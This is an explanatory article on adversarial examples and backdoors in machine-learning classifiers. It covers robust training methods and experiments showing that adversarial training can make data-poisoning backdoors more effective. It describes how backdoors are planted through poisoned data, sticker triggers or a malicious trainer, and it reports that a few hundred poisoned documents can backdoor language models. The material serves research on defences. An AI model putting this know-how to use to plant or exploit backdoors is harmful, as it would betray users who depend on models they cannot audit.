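# Why defences against adversarial examples may fail to stop backdoors

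## What are adversarial examples and backdoors?

Adversarial examples and backdoors can both make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer on an input that looks ordinary. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, which exploits a weakness that nobody put there on purpose. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that someone builds in during training, and it lets anyone who knows about it change the classifier's answer. A backdoor that works through slight changes to the input produces adversarial examples, so a defence that removed every adversarial example would seem to remove such backdoors too. Whether it does in practice depends on who trained the classifier and what the people relying on it can check.

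### Classifiers, losses and distances

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label from a fixed list. The input is a row of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the entries on a loan form. The label might be "stop sign" or "approve". A training algorithm produces the classifier by adjusting the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of correctly labelled examples.

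The data distribution assigns a probability to each pair of an input and its correct label. For a bank, it describes which loan applications arrive, how often, and what the right decision on each would be. Nobody sees the distribution itself, only samples from it. A loss is a number that measures how bad an answer is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average over the distribution is the error rate. A user can estimate that average by testing the classifier on examples held back from training. The estimate is reliable, but the user learns almost nothing from it about rare inputs, because an input that appears once in a billion applications barely changes the average.

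We need a measure of size, called a norm, to say whether a change is "slight". Suppose an input consists of three numbers, and someone adds 3 to the first, leaves the second alone and subtracts 4 from the third. The change is the vector (3, 0, −4).

- Its l0 norm is the number of entries that changed, here 2. (Strictly this is not a norm, because doubling a change does not double it, but the name has stuck.)
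- Its l2 norm is its ordinary straight-line length, √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5.
- Its l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single entry, here 4.

The choice of norm matters because a change can be small in one norm and large in another. A sticker on a road sign alters few pixels by a lot, so it can be small in l0 and large in l-infinity, while faint noise over the whole picture is large in l0 and small in l-infinity. Once a defender picks a norm and a maximum size, the set of all changes up to that size is called the perturbation ball.

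### Adversarial examples

If a classifier labels an input x correctly, an adversarial example for x is another input x′, within the perturbation ball around x, that the classifier labels incorrectly. The definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the correct label. For example, a person looking at a slightly altered photograph of a stop sign still sees a stop sign.

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, trace them to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective general method for attacking neural networks. An attacker who can see the weights computes which small changes to the input push the model most strongly towards a wrong answer, and applies them. An attacker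 who cannot see the weights can send the model queries, typically fewer than a thousand, and work from its replies. They can also craft the change on a substitute model, and it often works on the target too.

Honestly trained classifiers can also have adversarial examples, and a theorem about high-dimensional spaces suggests why. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) give the argument in *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes. If the inputs are strings of 10,000 bits, all equally likely, and the classifier is wrong on just 1% of them, then more than 98% of all strings lie within 300 bit flips of a string that the classifier gets wrong. In general, the number of flips needed grows with the square root of the input's length. The notes point out that the argument covers most inputs but not all, and that it assumes the bits are independent, which the pixels of a photograph are not.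 Still, it makes adversarial examples look less like the result of sloppy engineering and more like something a trainer has to work to avoid. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still considered it an open problem to design models that resist such attacks and stay accurate.

### Backdoors, and the two kinds of people who plant them

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a classifier of US street signs that classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point, so ordinary tests would have given a user little reason to suspect a problem. The change that activates a backdoor, here the sticker, is called the trigger. The backdoor key is the secret information needed to compute triggers. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning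 Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) compare the key to the password that opens a backdoor in conventional software. In a simple backdoor like the one in *BadNets*, the key is little more than a description of the sticker. In cryptographic backdoors, it can be a secret that lets its holder compute a different trigger for each input.

An outsider can plant a backdoor by tampering with only some of the training data, which is called data poisoning. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker with no knowledge of the model or the rest of the training set, and attacked face recognition systems trained on about 600,000 images. Around 50 poisoned images made the system mistake people for a chosen target more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present. Later work suggests that size does not protect language models from poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a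 Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. In models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents reliably planted a backdoor that disrupts the model's output, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

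A malicious trainer, who runs the whole training process and delivers the finished model, has far more power. In the setting that Gu and colleagues describe, the user specifies the structure of the network, receives the weights, and accepts them if the accuracy on held-out data reaches an agreed target. The trainer may add data, change the settings of the algorithm, or write the weights by hand. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, also lists malicious code and direct edits to the weights as ways to plant a backdoor. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues add another way, through the random numbers used in training, which few users would think to inspect.

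The threat is plausible because few organisations can afford to train large models themselves. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that customers increasingly outsource training to service providers, and that a few laboratories train the general-purpose models that many others build on.

Changing the training algorithm might weaken an attack by an outsider who supplies poisoned data, because somebody else runs the training honestly. But a malicious trainer doesn't have to run the agreed algorithm, and only has to deliver a model that passes whatever checks the user makes.

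### A bank and its loan classifier

The standard illustration comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). A bank hires an outside provider, called Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and the amount requested. The bank tests the classifier on past applications it had withheld, finds it accurate, and starts using it.

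The provider, however, has planted a backdoor and kept the key. With the key, it can take any customer's profile and find a tiny change that makes the classifier approve the loan. The change might affect only the last digits of the amount, so that the customer asks for $20,013 instead of $20,000. The provider can then sell this as a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank's accuracy test was valid, but profiles with exactly the right digits are so rare that a random sample of applications will practically never contain one. A careful bank would also test whether small changes to a profile can flip the decision, but it is far from obvious that this test can detect the backdoor.

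### How the two compare

| | Adversarial example | Backdoor from poisoned data | Backdoor from a malicious trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can exploit it? | Anyone who can query or inspect the model | Anyone who knows the trigger | The holder of the key, and anyone the holder helps |
| Does it need a secret? | No | Yes, though a visible trigger may leak | Yes, if the backdoor is well designed |
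| When does it arise? | In ordinary training, without anyone's intent | When poisoned examples enter the training data | While the trainer builds the model |
| Does honest training remove it? | No | No: honest training on the poisoned data is what installs it | Yes, if the data and the random numbers are honest too |

Adversarial examples and backdoors overlap more than the table suggests. Some adversarial examples come from a single fixed change that fools the model on most inputs, and *Backdoor Learning* (2020), a survey, acknowledges that these seem to be the same as a triggered backdoor. According to the survey, the difference is that a backdoor attacker knows the trigger beforehand, while an attacker using adversarial examples has to compute the change from the model's behaviour. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes the difference in terms of features, which are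 patterns that the model treats as evidence for a label. An attacker using adversarial examples searches the model for such a pattern, while a backdoor attacker introduces one during training.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from natural adversarial examples partly by the need for a secret key and partly by size, since their triggers can be far smaller than the square-root distance at which geometry makes errors likely. The first distinction is somewhat doubtful. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that for one of these constructions, an outsider can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the ones the key provides. A key gives its holder an advantage only if nobody can do as well without it, and that needs a separate proof.

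### Why robustness would seem to stop backdoors

Suppose the classifier labels x correctly, and the holder of a key applies a trigger that turns x into x′ and fits inside the perturbation ball. The change is slight, so the correct label stays the same, but the classifier now gives a different one. That makes x′ an adversarial example by definition, no matter who planted the backdoor or how. So a classifier with no adversarial examples inside the ball has no working backdoor whose triggers fit inside it.

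This is a good argument for robust training, which is meant to make a classifier keep its answer under every allowed change. It works by lowering the robust loss (the worst loss that an allowed change to an input can cause, averaged over inputs). If it succeeded completely, a bank worried about doctored loan applications would be protected from small-trigger backdoors without needing a separate defence.

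However, the conclusion covers only changes to the input that stay within the ball. A defence against faint noise, measured in l-infinity, gives no guarantee against a trigger such as a yellow sticker. A harder problem is that the argument assumes a classifier with no adversarial examples, while the bank has only a stranger's claim that its classifier is robust. Suppose a trainer could deliver a model in which every input has an adversarial example, and no feasible test could distinguish it from a robust one (the property that Goldwasser and colleagues formally define as undetectability). The argument would still be true, but it wouldn't help the bank. Gu and colleagues already suspected in 2017 that backdoors in outsourced networks would remain even if adversarial inputs were solved, because networks normally detect particular properties of an input and treat them specially, but there was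 no proof at the time.

### What "no feasible test" means

Cryptographers call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, where n measures the size of the problem, such as the length of a secret key in bits. The algorithm may also make random choices. When n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while trying every 100-bit key takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, which no computer will finish.

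A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1 divided by any fixed power of n. For example, 1/2ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n⁵ is not. The definition is this strict so that an efficient attack with a negligible chance of success still has only a negligible chance after being repeated any feasible number of times.

Computational indistinguishability combines the two ideas. Suppose the bank's auditor receives one classifier, which came from either the honest training procedure or a backdooring one, and has to say which. The auditor's advantage is the difference between how often they answer "backdoored" when the classifier is backdoored and how often they give that answer when it is honest. An auditor who answers "backdoored" 51% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second has an advantage of 0.01. The two procedures are computationally indistinguishable if every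 efficient auditor, including one using a test that nobody has invented yet, has only a negligible advantage. The backdoored classifier must then be about as accurate as the honest one, because measuring accuracy is itself an efficient test.

The backdoors are only computationally undetectable, since an auditor with unlimited time could try all the keys. Vassilev and colleagues describe the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues as "information-theoretically" undetectable, which would mean that even unlimited computing power could not expose them, but the 2022 paper proves only the computational version. The proofs also assume that certain problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points), have no efficient solution. Nobody has proved these assumptions, though Bogdanov and colleagues note that the ones behind their own construction came under extensive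 scrutiny during the effort to standardise encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

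## How does robust training defend against adversarial examples?

Robust training is much harder than ordinary training, mostly because a perturbation ball contains far too many changes for anyone to try them all.

### From the ordinary loss to the robust loss

Let h be a classifier, X a random input and Y its correct label. Ordinary training looks for an h that makes the expected loss small:

L(h) = E[ ℓ(h(X), Y) ]

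Here ℓ is the loss on a single input and E is the average over the data distribution. Robust training replaces L(h) with the robust loss, which Goldwasser and colleagues write as:

r(h) = E[ max over Δ in B of ℓ(h(X + Δ), Y) ]

Δ is a change that an attacker adds to the input X, and B is the perturbation ball. The term ℓ(h(X + Δ), Y) is the loss on the changed input, measured against the original input's label, Y. The maximum is the highest loss that any change in the ball can cause, and E averages this loss over all inputs.

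Suppose a classifier gets 5 out of 100 test images wrong, and 40 of the other 95 have an adversarial example inside the ball. With a loss of 1 for each wrong answer, the ordinary loss is 0.05 and the robust loss is 0.45. The robust accuracy, which is 1 minus the robust loss, is 55%.

Finding the h with the smallest r(h) is a min-max problem. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) splits it into two nested problems. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change to a given input that most increases the classifier's loss. In the outer problem, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Because the attacker chooses the change after seeing the classifier, a low robust loss gives protection even from someone who knows all the weights.

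The formula compares the classifier's answer on the changed input with the original label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, point out that other researchers compare it with the classifier's answer on the original input, or with the correct label of the changed input. The three comparisons give the same result if the classifier labels the original input correctly and no change within the ball alters the correct label. If the ball is too large, a change can alter the correct label, and the robust loss can then penalise a classifier for answering correctly. Mądry and colleagues give the extreme case of an attacker who is allowed to change every pixel by more than half its range, and so can turn any picture into the same grey rectangle, which no classifier could label correctly.

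### A linear classifier worked by hand

For a linear classifier, we can solve the inner problem exactly. Such a classifier multiplies each entry of the input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is this sum multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the classifier is right. With weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), input x = (1, 0.5, 1), and correct label +1, the margin is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.

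Suppose an attacker can change each entry by at most ε, so the allowed changes form an l-infinity ball of size ε. Each entry contributes separately to the sum, so the attacker can choose each change separately. Lowering the first entry by ε reduces the margin by 2ε. Raising the second, whose weight is negative, reduces it by ε, and lowering the third reduces it by 0.5ε. The total reduction is 3.5ε, where 3.5 is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, called the l1 norm of w. In general, the worst change lowers the margin by exactly ε times the l1 norm of w.

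| Size of change ε | Worst changed input | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5, 1) | 2 | right |
| 0.3 | (0.7, 0.8, 0.7) | 0.95 | right |
| 0.6 | (0.4, 1.1, 0.4) | −0.1 | wrong |

The calculation for ε = 0.3 is a certificate because it proves that no allowed change to this input alters the answer. The answer flips at ε = 2/3.5, or about 0.57, so at ε = 0.6 the attacker has an adversarial example.

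The same arithmetic shows why faint noise can lower the margin so much for an image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If each has a weight of 0.01, the l1 norm of the weights is about 31, and changing every number by 0.03 lowers the margin by more than 0.9, compared with 0.0003 for changing only one.

Robust training is also simple for a linear classifier. The trainer computes the loss from the margin minus ε times the l1 norm of w, rather than from the margin itself. This favours classifiers that don't spread large weights over many entries. There is no such formula for neural networks, because their output is not linear in the input. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes computing the exact worst case as intractable. At the time, exact methods could take hours for a single input, even on a network with a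 few hundred hidden units. Trainers therefore estimate the inner maximum from below or from above.

### Adversarial training: a lower bound

Adversarial training estimates the maximum by attacking the network during training. Mądry and colleagues use an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows for an l-infinity ball of size ε:

1. Take a training input and move it to a random point inside its ball.
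2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This shows, for each entry, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every entry by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If an entry is now more than ε away from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the changed input, still using the original label.

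On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attack used seven steps of size 2 within a ball of radius 8, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Researchers usually write this radius as 8/255, about 3% of the full range.

It isn't obvious that step 6 reduces the robust loss, because the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions, the gradient at the exact worst change gives a valid direction for lowering the maximum loss. Neither condition quite holds here, because common networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD only approximates the worst change. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments, in which the loss on attacked inputs fell steadily during training.

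They also tested whether PGD misses much worse changes by running it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different points in the ball, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that a network which resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. The test is reasonable evidence about that family of attacks, but they acknowledge that it can't exclude an isolated bad point that gradients don't lead to.

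The protection from robust training depends heavily on the strength of the attack used. An older method than PGD takes one large step instead of several small ones, which finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks that allowed large perturbations, the networks learned to handle those attacks but had no resistance to PGD.

As Raghunathan and colleagues explain, any attack finds one particular change, so the loss it achieves is at most the true maximum. Training against the attack therefore minimises a lower bound, which can become small either because the network becomes robust or because the attack stops working. The attack may stop working, for instance, if the loss curves so sharply around the training inputs that the gradient there is a poor guide to the loss elsewhere in the ball. Several early defences failed this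 way. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, recall that attackers broke many of the defences submitted to one major conference before the reviewers had finished reading the papers.

Training for longer doesn't necessarily help either. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes "robust overfitting", in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks just after the trainer first reduces the size of the weight updates, then falls significantly as training continues.

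### Convex relaxations: an upper bound

The alternative is to replace the network with a simpler model whose possible outputs include all of the network's and some others. If even the worst of these outputs is harmless, so is the network's worst output. This replacement is called a relaxation. It is convex if the set of possible outputs has no dents or holes, which makes the worst case easy to compute.

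Wong and Kolter apply this to networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into 0. They first compute, layer by layer, a range that each unit's input must stay in while the picture varies within its ball. A unit needs no approximation if its range is entirely positive, because it then just copies its input, or entirely negative, because it then always outputs 0.

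The difficulty comes from units whose input can be either negative or positive. Suppose a unit's input can lie anywhere from −1 to 3. The unit outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its graph is a line that bends at 0. Wong and Kolter allow any output in the triangle between this bent line and the straight line joining its two ends. At an input of 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle includes outputs up to 0.75.

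After this replacement, the search for the worst case becomes a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve reliably. For each wrong label, the program finds the smallest lead that the correct label's score can have over that label's score. If the lead is positive for every wrong label, no change in the ball can alter the answer, and the input has a certificate. Otherwise, the attack it finds may rely on outputs that the triangles allow but the network can't produce, so a missing certificate doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists.

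Solving a full linear program for every training image would take too long, so Wong and Kolter use duality. Each program has a partner problem, called its dual, and any valid solution to the dual, even a poor one, gives a correct bound. Wong and Kolter get a good solution from a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. The trainer can then minimise the upper bound directly.

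In their tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. PGD caused an error rate of 4.11% on the robustly trained network, and the relaxation proved that no attack could cause more than 5.82%, so the worst-case error rate must lie between the two. For an ordinary network of the same design, PGD caused an error rate of 81.68% and the upper bound was 100%, which guarantees nothing. Robust training raised the error rate on unchanged digits only from 1.07% to 1.80%.

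At about the same time, Raghunathan and colleagues used a method closer to the linear example. The margin of any network falls by at most ε times the largest l1 norm that its gradient reaches anywhere in the ball. For a linear classifier the gradient is w everywhere, so this bound reduces to the earlier formula. They bounded this largest norm for networks with one hidden layer using semidefinite programming, which generalises linear programming. On MNIST with the same 0.1 limit, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 35%. Wong and Kolter attribute their better figure largely to their method's ability to handle deeper networks with convolutional layers, the usual design for images.

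All these figures date from 2018 or earlier and come from small problems. On photographs of house numbers, Wong and Kolter could guarantee an error rate of just over 40% for changes of only 0.01, and they considered the method infeasible for large photographs. Their MNIST network took about five hours to train, using between a hundred and a thousand times the computation of ordinary training. Computing costs have fallen since, but in the course *CSCI 699*, Sharan (2025) still describes exact solvers and convex relaxations as computationally demanding. Randomised smoothing, which certifies a prediction by adding random noise to the input, requires less computation.

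A certificate from these methods is valid for any network, but it is often useless unless the network was trained with the same relaxation. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, found that earlier relaxations gave loose bounds on networks trained in other ways. They designed a tighter relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth and obtained meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without it.

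### How robust are the best classifiers?

Researchers compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on it. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, for l-infinity changes of up to 8/255, gets 93.6% of unchanged images right and 75.28% under attack. In 2017, the corresponding figures for Mądry and colleagues were 87.3% and 45.8%, and their attack was weaker than AutoAttack. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts a different network at the top of the same leaderboard, though with the same underlying architecture.)

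That is substantial progress, but an attacker still succeeds on about a quarter of the images, even though the allowed changes are small. Progress also seems to have slowed, because the newest model in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 list for these changes dates from 2024. The averages are lower, especially on harder benchmarks such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

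| Benchmark | Allowed change | Average accuracy of robust models, unchanged images | Average accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

These scores measure accuracy under the attacks tried, so they are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy rather than certified accuracies, and a better attack could lower them.

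The table also shows that robustness reduces accuracy on unchanged images. The last column overstates the loss, because the best ordinary models often have a stronger architecture. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap shrank to between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

Sharan works through an example, due to Tsipras and colleagues, in which no classifier can be both robust and close to 100% accurate. Suppose the first entry of an input is +1 or −1 and matches the correct label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 entries are almost pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1, but each leans towards the correct label by 0.03. The noise mostly cancels in their average, so a classifier that uses the average is right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each of these entries by 0.06 towards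 the wrong label reverses the lean, and the classifier is then wrong more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first entry is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Robust classifiers also need to be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every image to the same class. Sharan cites a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke that suggests this pattern is general. Fitting n noisy examples with d entries each takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them with a function that changes slowly, as a robust classifier must, takes roughly n times d.

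### Limits from geometry

The square-root limit on strings of random bits applies however long someone trains the classifier. Diochnos and colleagues calculated its constants for strings of d bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs and d is large, flipping fewer than 1.17√d bits is enough to reach an error from half of all inputs, and flipping 2.34√d bits is enough for 99% of them.

The earlier case of 10,000 bits shows where these numbers come from. A random string contains about 5,000 ones, with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose the classifier is wrong on the 1% of strings with the fewest ones (fewer than about 4,884). An attacker can reach this set from a string with 5,000 ones by turning 117 of them into zeros. Half of all strings have 5,000 ones or fewer, so 117 flips, or 1.17 times √10,000, are enough for those strings. The trainer can't do better by arranging the errors differently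 because, by a theorem called the isoperimetric inequality, no other set of the same size has fewer strings nearby.

Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In general, according to Goldwasser and colleagues, a random input with d entries very probably lies within about √d of the boundary where a classifier's answer changes, unless the classifier is trivial.

How much this limits a defence depends on the norm. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) studies images whose pixels take any value from 0 to 1. If an attacker may change a few pixels completely, the critical number of pixels again grows like √d. In the l2 norm, the critical distance doesn't grow with d. Suppose two classes each fill half of the space of possible images evenly. The paper's formula then implies that, for at least one class, more than 99.9% of the images are either misclassified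 or within l2 distance 1 of an error. For comparison, opposite corners of the space are about 55 apart for images with 3,072 entries. For small l-infinity changes, however, the formula gives no useful limit, so it doesn't rule out a classifier that withstands every change of 8/255.

Real photographs of a class are concentrated in a tiny part of the space, and the more concentrated they are, the weaker the limit becomes. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate this by enlarging handwritten digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. This raises the dimension d without changing the task, and they prove that it makes the digits no easier to attack in relation to their size. CIFAR-10 photographs have about as many entries as digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, but they were far easier to attack, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the complexity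 of the images matters more than their dimension, and that nobody can compute the true limit for real photographs.

A classifier can also avoid these limits by declining to answer on unfamiliar inputs. An attacker could still make it decline, which might be nearly as harmful as a wrong answer.

### Limits from computation

A robust classifier could also exist without any trainer being able to find it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known classifiers have adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has discovered the right algorithm yet. They argue against the data explanation and prove that the computational one is possible.

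Suppose the learner has a finite list of candidate classifiers, at least one of them robust, and picks the one with the lowest robust loss on the training data. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a modest amount of data is enough even for an enormous list. But the time needed to search the list grows in proportion to its length.

They then construct a task on which this gap seems unavoidable. An efficient algorithm can learn an accurate classifier for the task, and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify a robust one. But any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data needs exponentially many steps to find a robust classifier. Most standard methods learn this way, including the gradient descent used to train neural networks.

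Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, extend the result to every efficient algorithm, under a standard cryptographic assumption. In their task, the classifier has to tell truly random strings from strings produced by a generator that depends on the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can tell the strings apart efficiently. A classifier for the task can also tolerate very large changes, because the generator's strings are so rare that a random string is almost never close to one. Without the primes, no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing. Bubeck and colleagues then add an entry to each input that reveals the label, which makes ordinary learning trivial. But an attacker can overwrite that entry with a small change, and an efficient learner can then do no better than before the entry was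 added. The task is therefore learnable robustly from a small amount of data, but not efficiently.

These tasks are artificial, and neither paper shows that recognising photographs resembles them. People seem to recognise images accurately and robustly, which Bubeck and colleagues take as evidence that robust classifiers for images exist. So the low scores on ImageNet could reflect a computational barrier or the limits of current methods.

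### What the guarantee presupposes

Like the yellow sticker, some other changes fall outside the usual ball. Wong and Kolter mention specially made glasses that fooled a face recognition system and small rotations that fooled image classifiers, neither of which is a small change in l-infinity. Protection can also end abruptly for larger changes within the chosen norm. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the changes exceeded that size.

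The guarantee also assumes that the trainer minimised the robust loss, and the bank in the loan example has to trust the provider's claim that it did. The bank can run PGD itself, but this gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, and a provider who controls every weight can try to build a network whose gradients don't help PGD find adversarial examples. The evidence for trusting PGD comes from experiments on networks that nobody had designed to defeat it.

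The robust loss is an average over labelled examples, and training treats those labels as correct. If an outsider has added images of stop signs with a sticker on them and labelled the images "speed limit", robust training teaches the network to give that wrong answer, and to keep giving it when the image changes slightly. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) state in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* that adversarial training cannot defend against backdoors when the training data is poisoned.

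## Does robust training stop backdoors planted through poisoned data?

Robust training stops some backdoors planted through poisoned data and makes others work better. The outcome depends mostly on whether the changes the trainer allows for can destroy the trigger. Niu and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say adversarial training cannot help once the data is poisoned.

Robust training learns from the poisoned examples along with the clean ones, and a large trigger such as the yellow sticker lies outside the ball of small changes that it trains the classifier to resist. Robust training can even make the classifier rely more on the trigger, as a small example shows.

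### A toy case

Suppose each input belongs to class A or class B and has two entries, a natural entry and a trigger entry. The natural entry is +0.05 for every A and −0.05 for every B. The trigger entry is normally 0. The training set has 50 As and 50 Bs. An attacker sets the trigger entry of five As to 1 but doesn't change their labels, so someone checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

Ordinary training can get all 100 examples right by using only the sign of the natural entry. The resulting classifier ignores the trigger, so the attack fails.

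Now suppose the trainer uses robust training with ε = 0.1, so an attack can change each entry by up to 0.1. The worst allowed change moves the natural entry of an A from 0.05 to −0.05, the value for a B, and moves the natural entry of a B from −0.05 to 0.05. A classifier that relies on this entry is wrong on every example under attack. But the attack can only lower the trigger entry from 1 to 0.9 where the trigger is present, and raise it from 0 to 0.1 where it is absent. A classifier that answers A when the trigger entry is above 0.5, and B otherwise, never changes its answer under attack.

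This second classifier labels the five poisoned As and all 50 Bs correctly and the other 45 As incorrectly, so its robust loss is 0.45. No classifier can do better, because an unpoisoned A and a B can both become (0, 0), and any label for that point is wrong for one of the two classes. Robust training therefore picks a classifier that labels any B as an A once someone adds the trigger.

A real robust classifier loses far less accuracy than the toy one, because photographs have many natural features and some are large enough to survive the allowed changes. But robust training still pushes it to drop small natural features and keep large planted ones. In the toy case, an entry remains useful if its two values are more than 2ε apart, because an attacker can move each value by ε towards the other. With ε = 0.1, a trigger of size 0.15 would have been useless to the classifier too. An ε above 0.5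 would have erased even the trigger of size 1, but also every natural feature of that size or smaller.

The effect of robust training also depends on how the attacker labels the poisoned examples. If the attacker adds the trigger to some Bs and labels them A, the natural entry still indicates B, so even ordinary training has to use the trigger to fit those examples. Because the attack already works under ordinary training, robust training does little to strengthen it.

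The toy case leaves out at least one complication, which is that a stronger trigger isn't always better for the attacker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a mathematical analysis of ordinary training, points out that a stronger trigger makes the poisoned examples easier to classify, which can reduce their influence on the model.

### Experiments in which robust training helped the attacker

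In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), Weng, Lee and Wu compared ordinary and adversarial training on the same poisoned data. They added a patch, the trigger, to the bottom-right corner of 5% of the training images, all from the target class, and kept the correct labels. The patch measured 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. The adversarial training used PGD with settings based on those of Mądry and colleagues. The trigger's success rate is the share of test images with the patch that the network assigns to the target class.

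| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, unchanged images | Accuracy under PGD | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

On all three datasets, the network that better resisted adversarial examples was much more vulnerable to the backdoor. The ImageNet result is the most striking, because the attack barely worked against ordinary training.

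Weng and colleagues found the same pattern with certified training. They used interval bound propagation, which computes a range for every unit in the network and trains on the resulting upper bound on the loss. On MNIST, the trigger's success rate rose from 36.3% to 92.4%, even though the network had certificates for 84.1% of test images. On CIFAR-10, with only 0.5% of the data poisoned, it rose from 81.8% to 100%. The certificates don't rule this out because they cover only changes within a ball around each image, and adding the trigger patch moves the image outside that ball.

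Adversarial training also made backdoors more effective when the attacker poisoned less data or used a smaller trigger. When Weng and colleagues poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 images instead of 5%, the trigger worked 15.2% of the time after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training. With 5% of the images poisoned and a single-pixel trigger, it worked 31.1% of the time after ordinary training and 69.8% after adversarial training.

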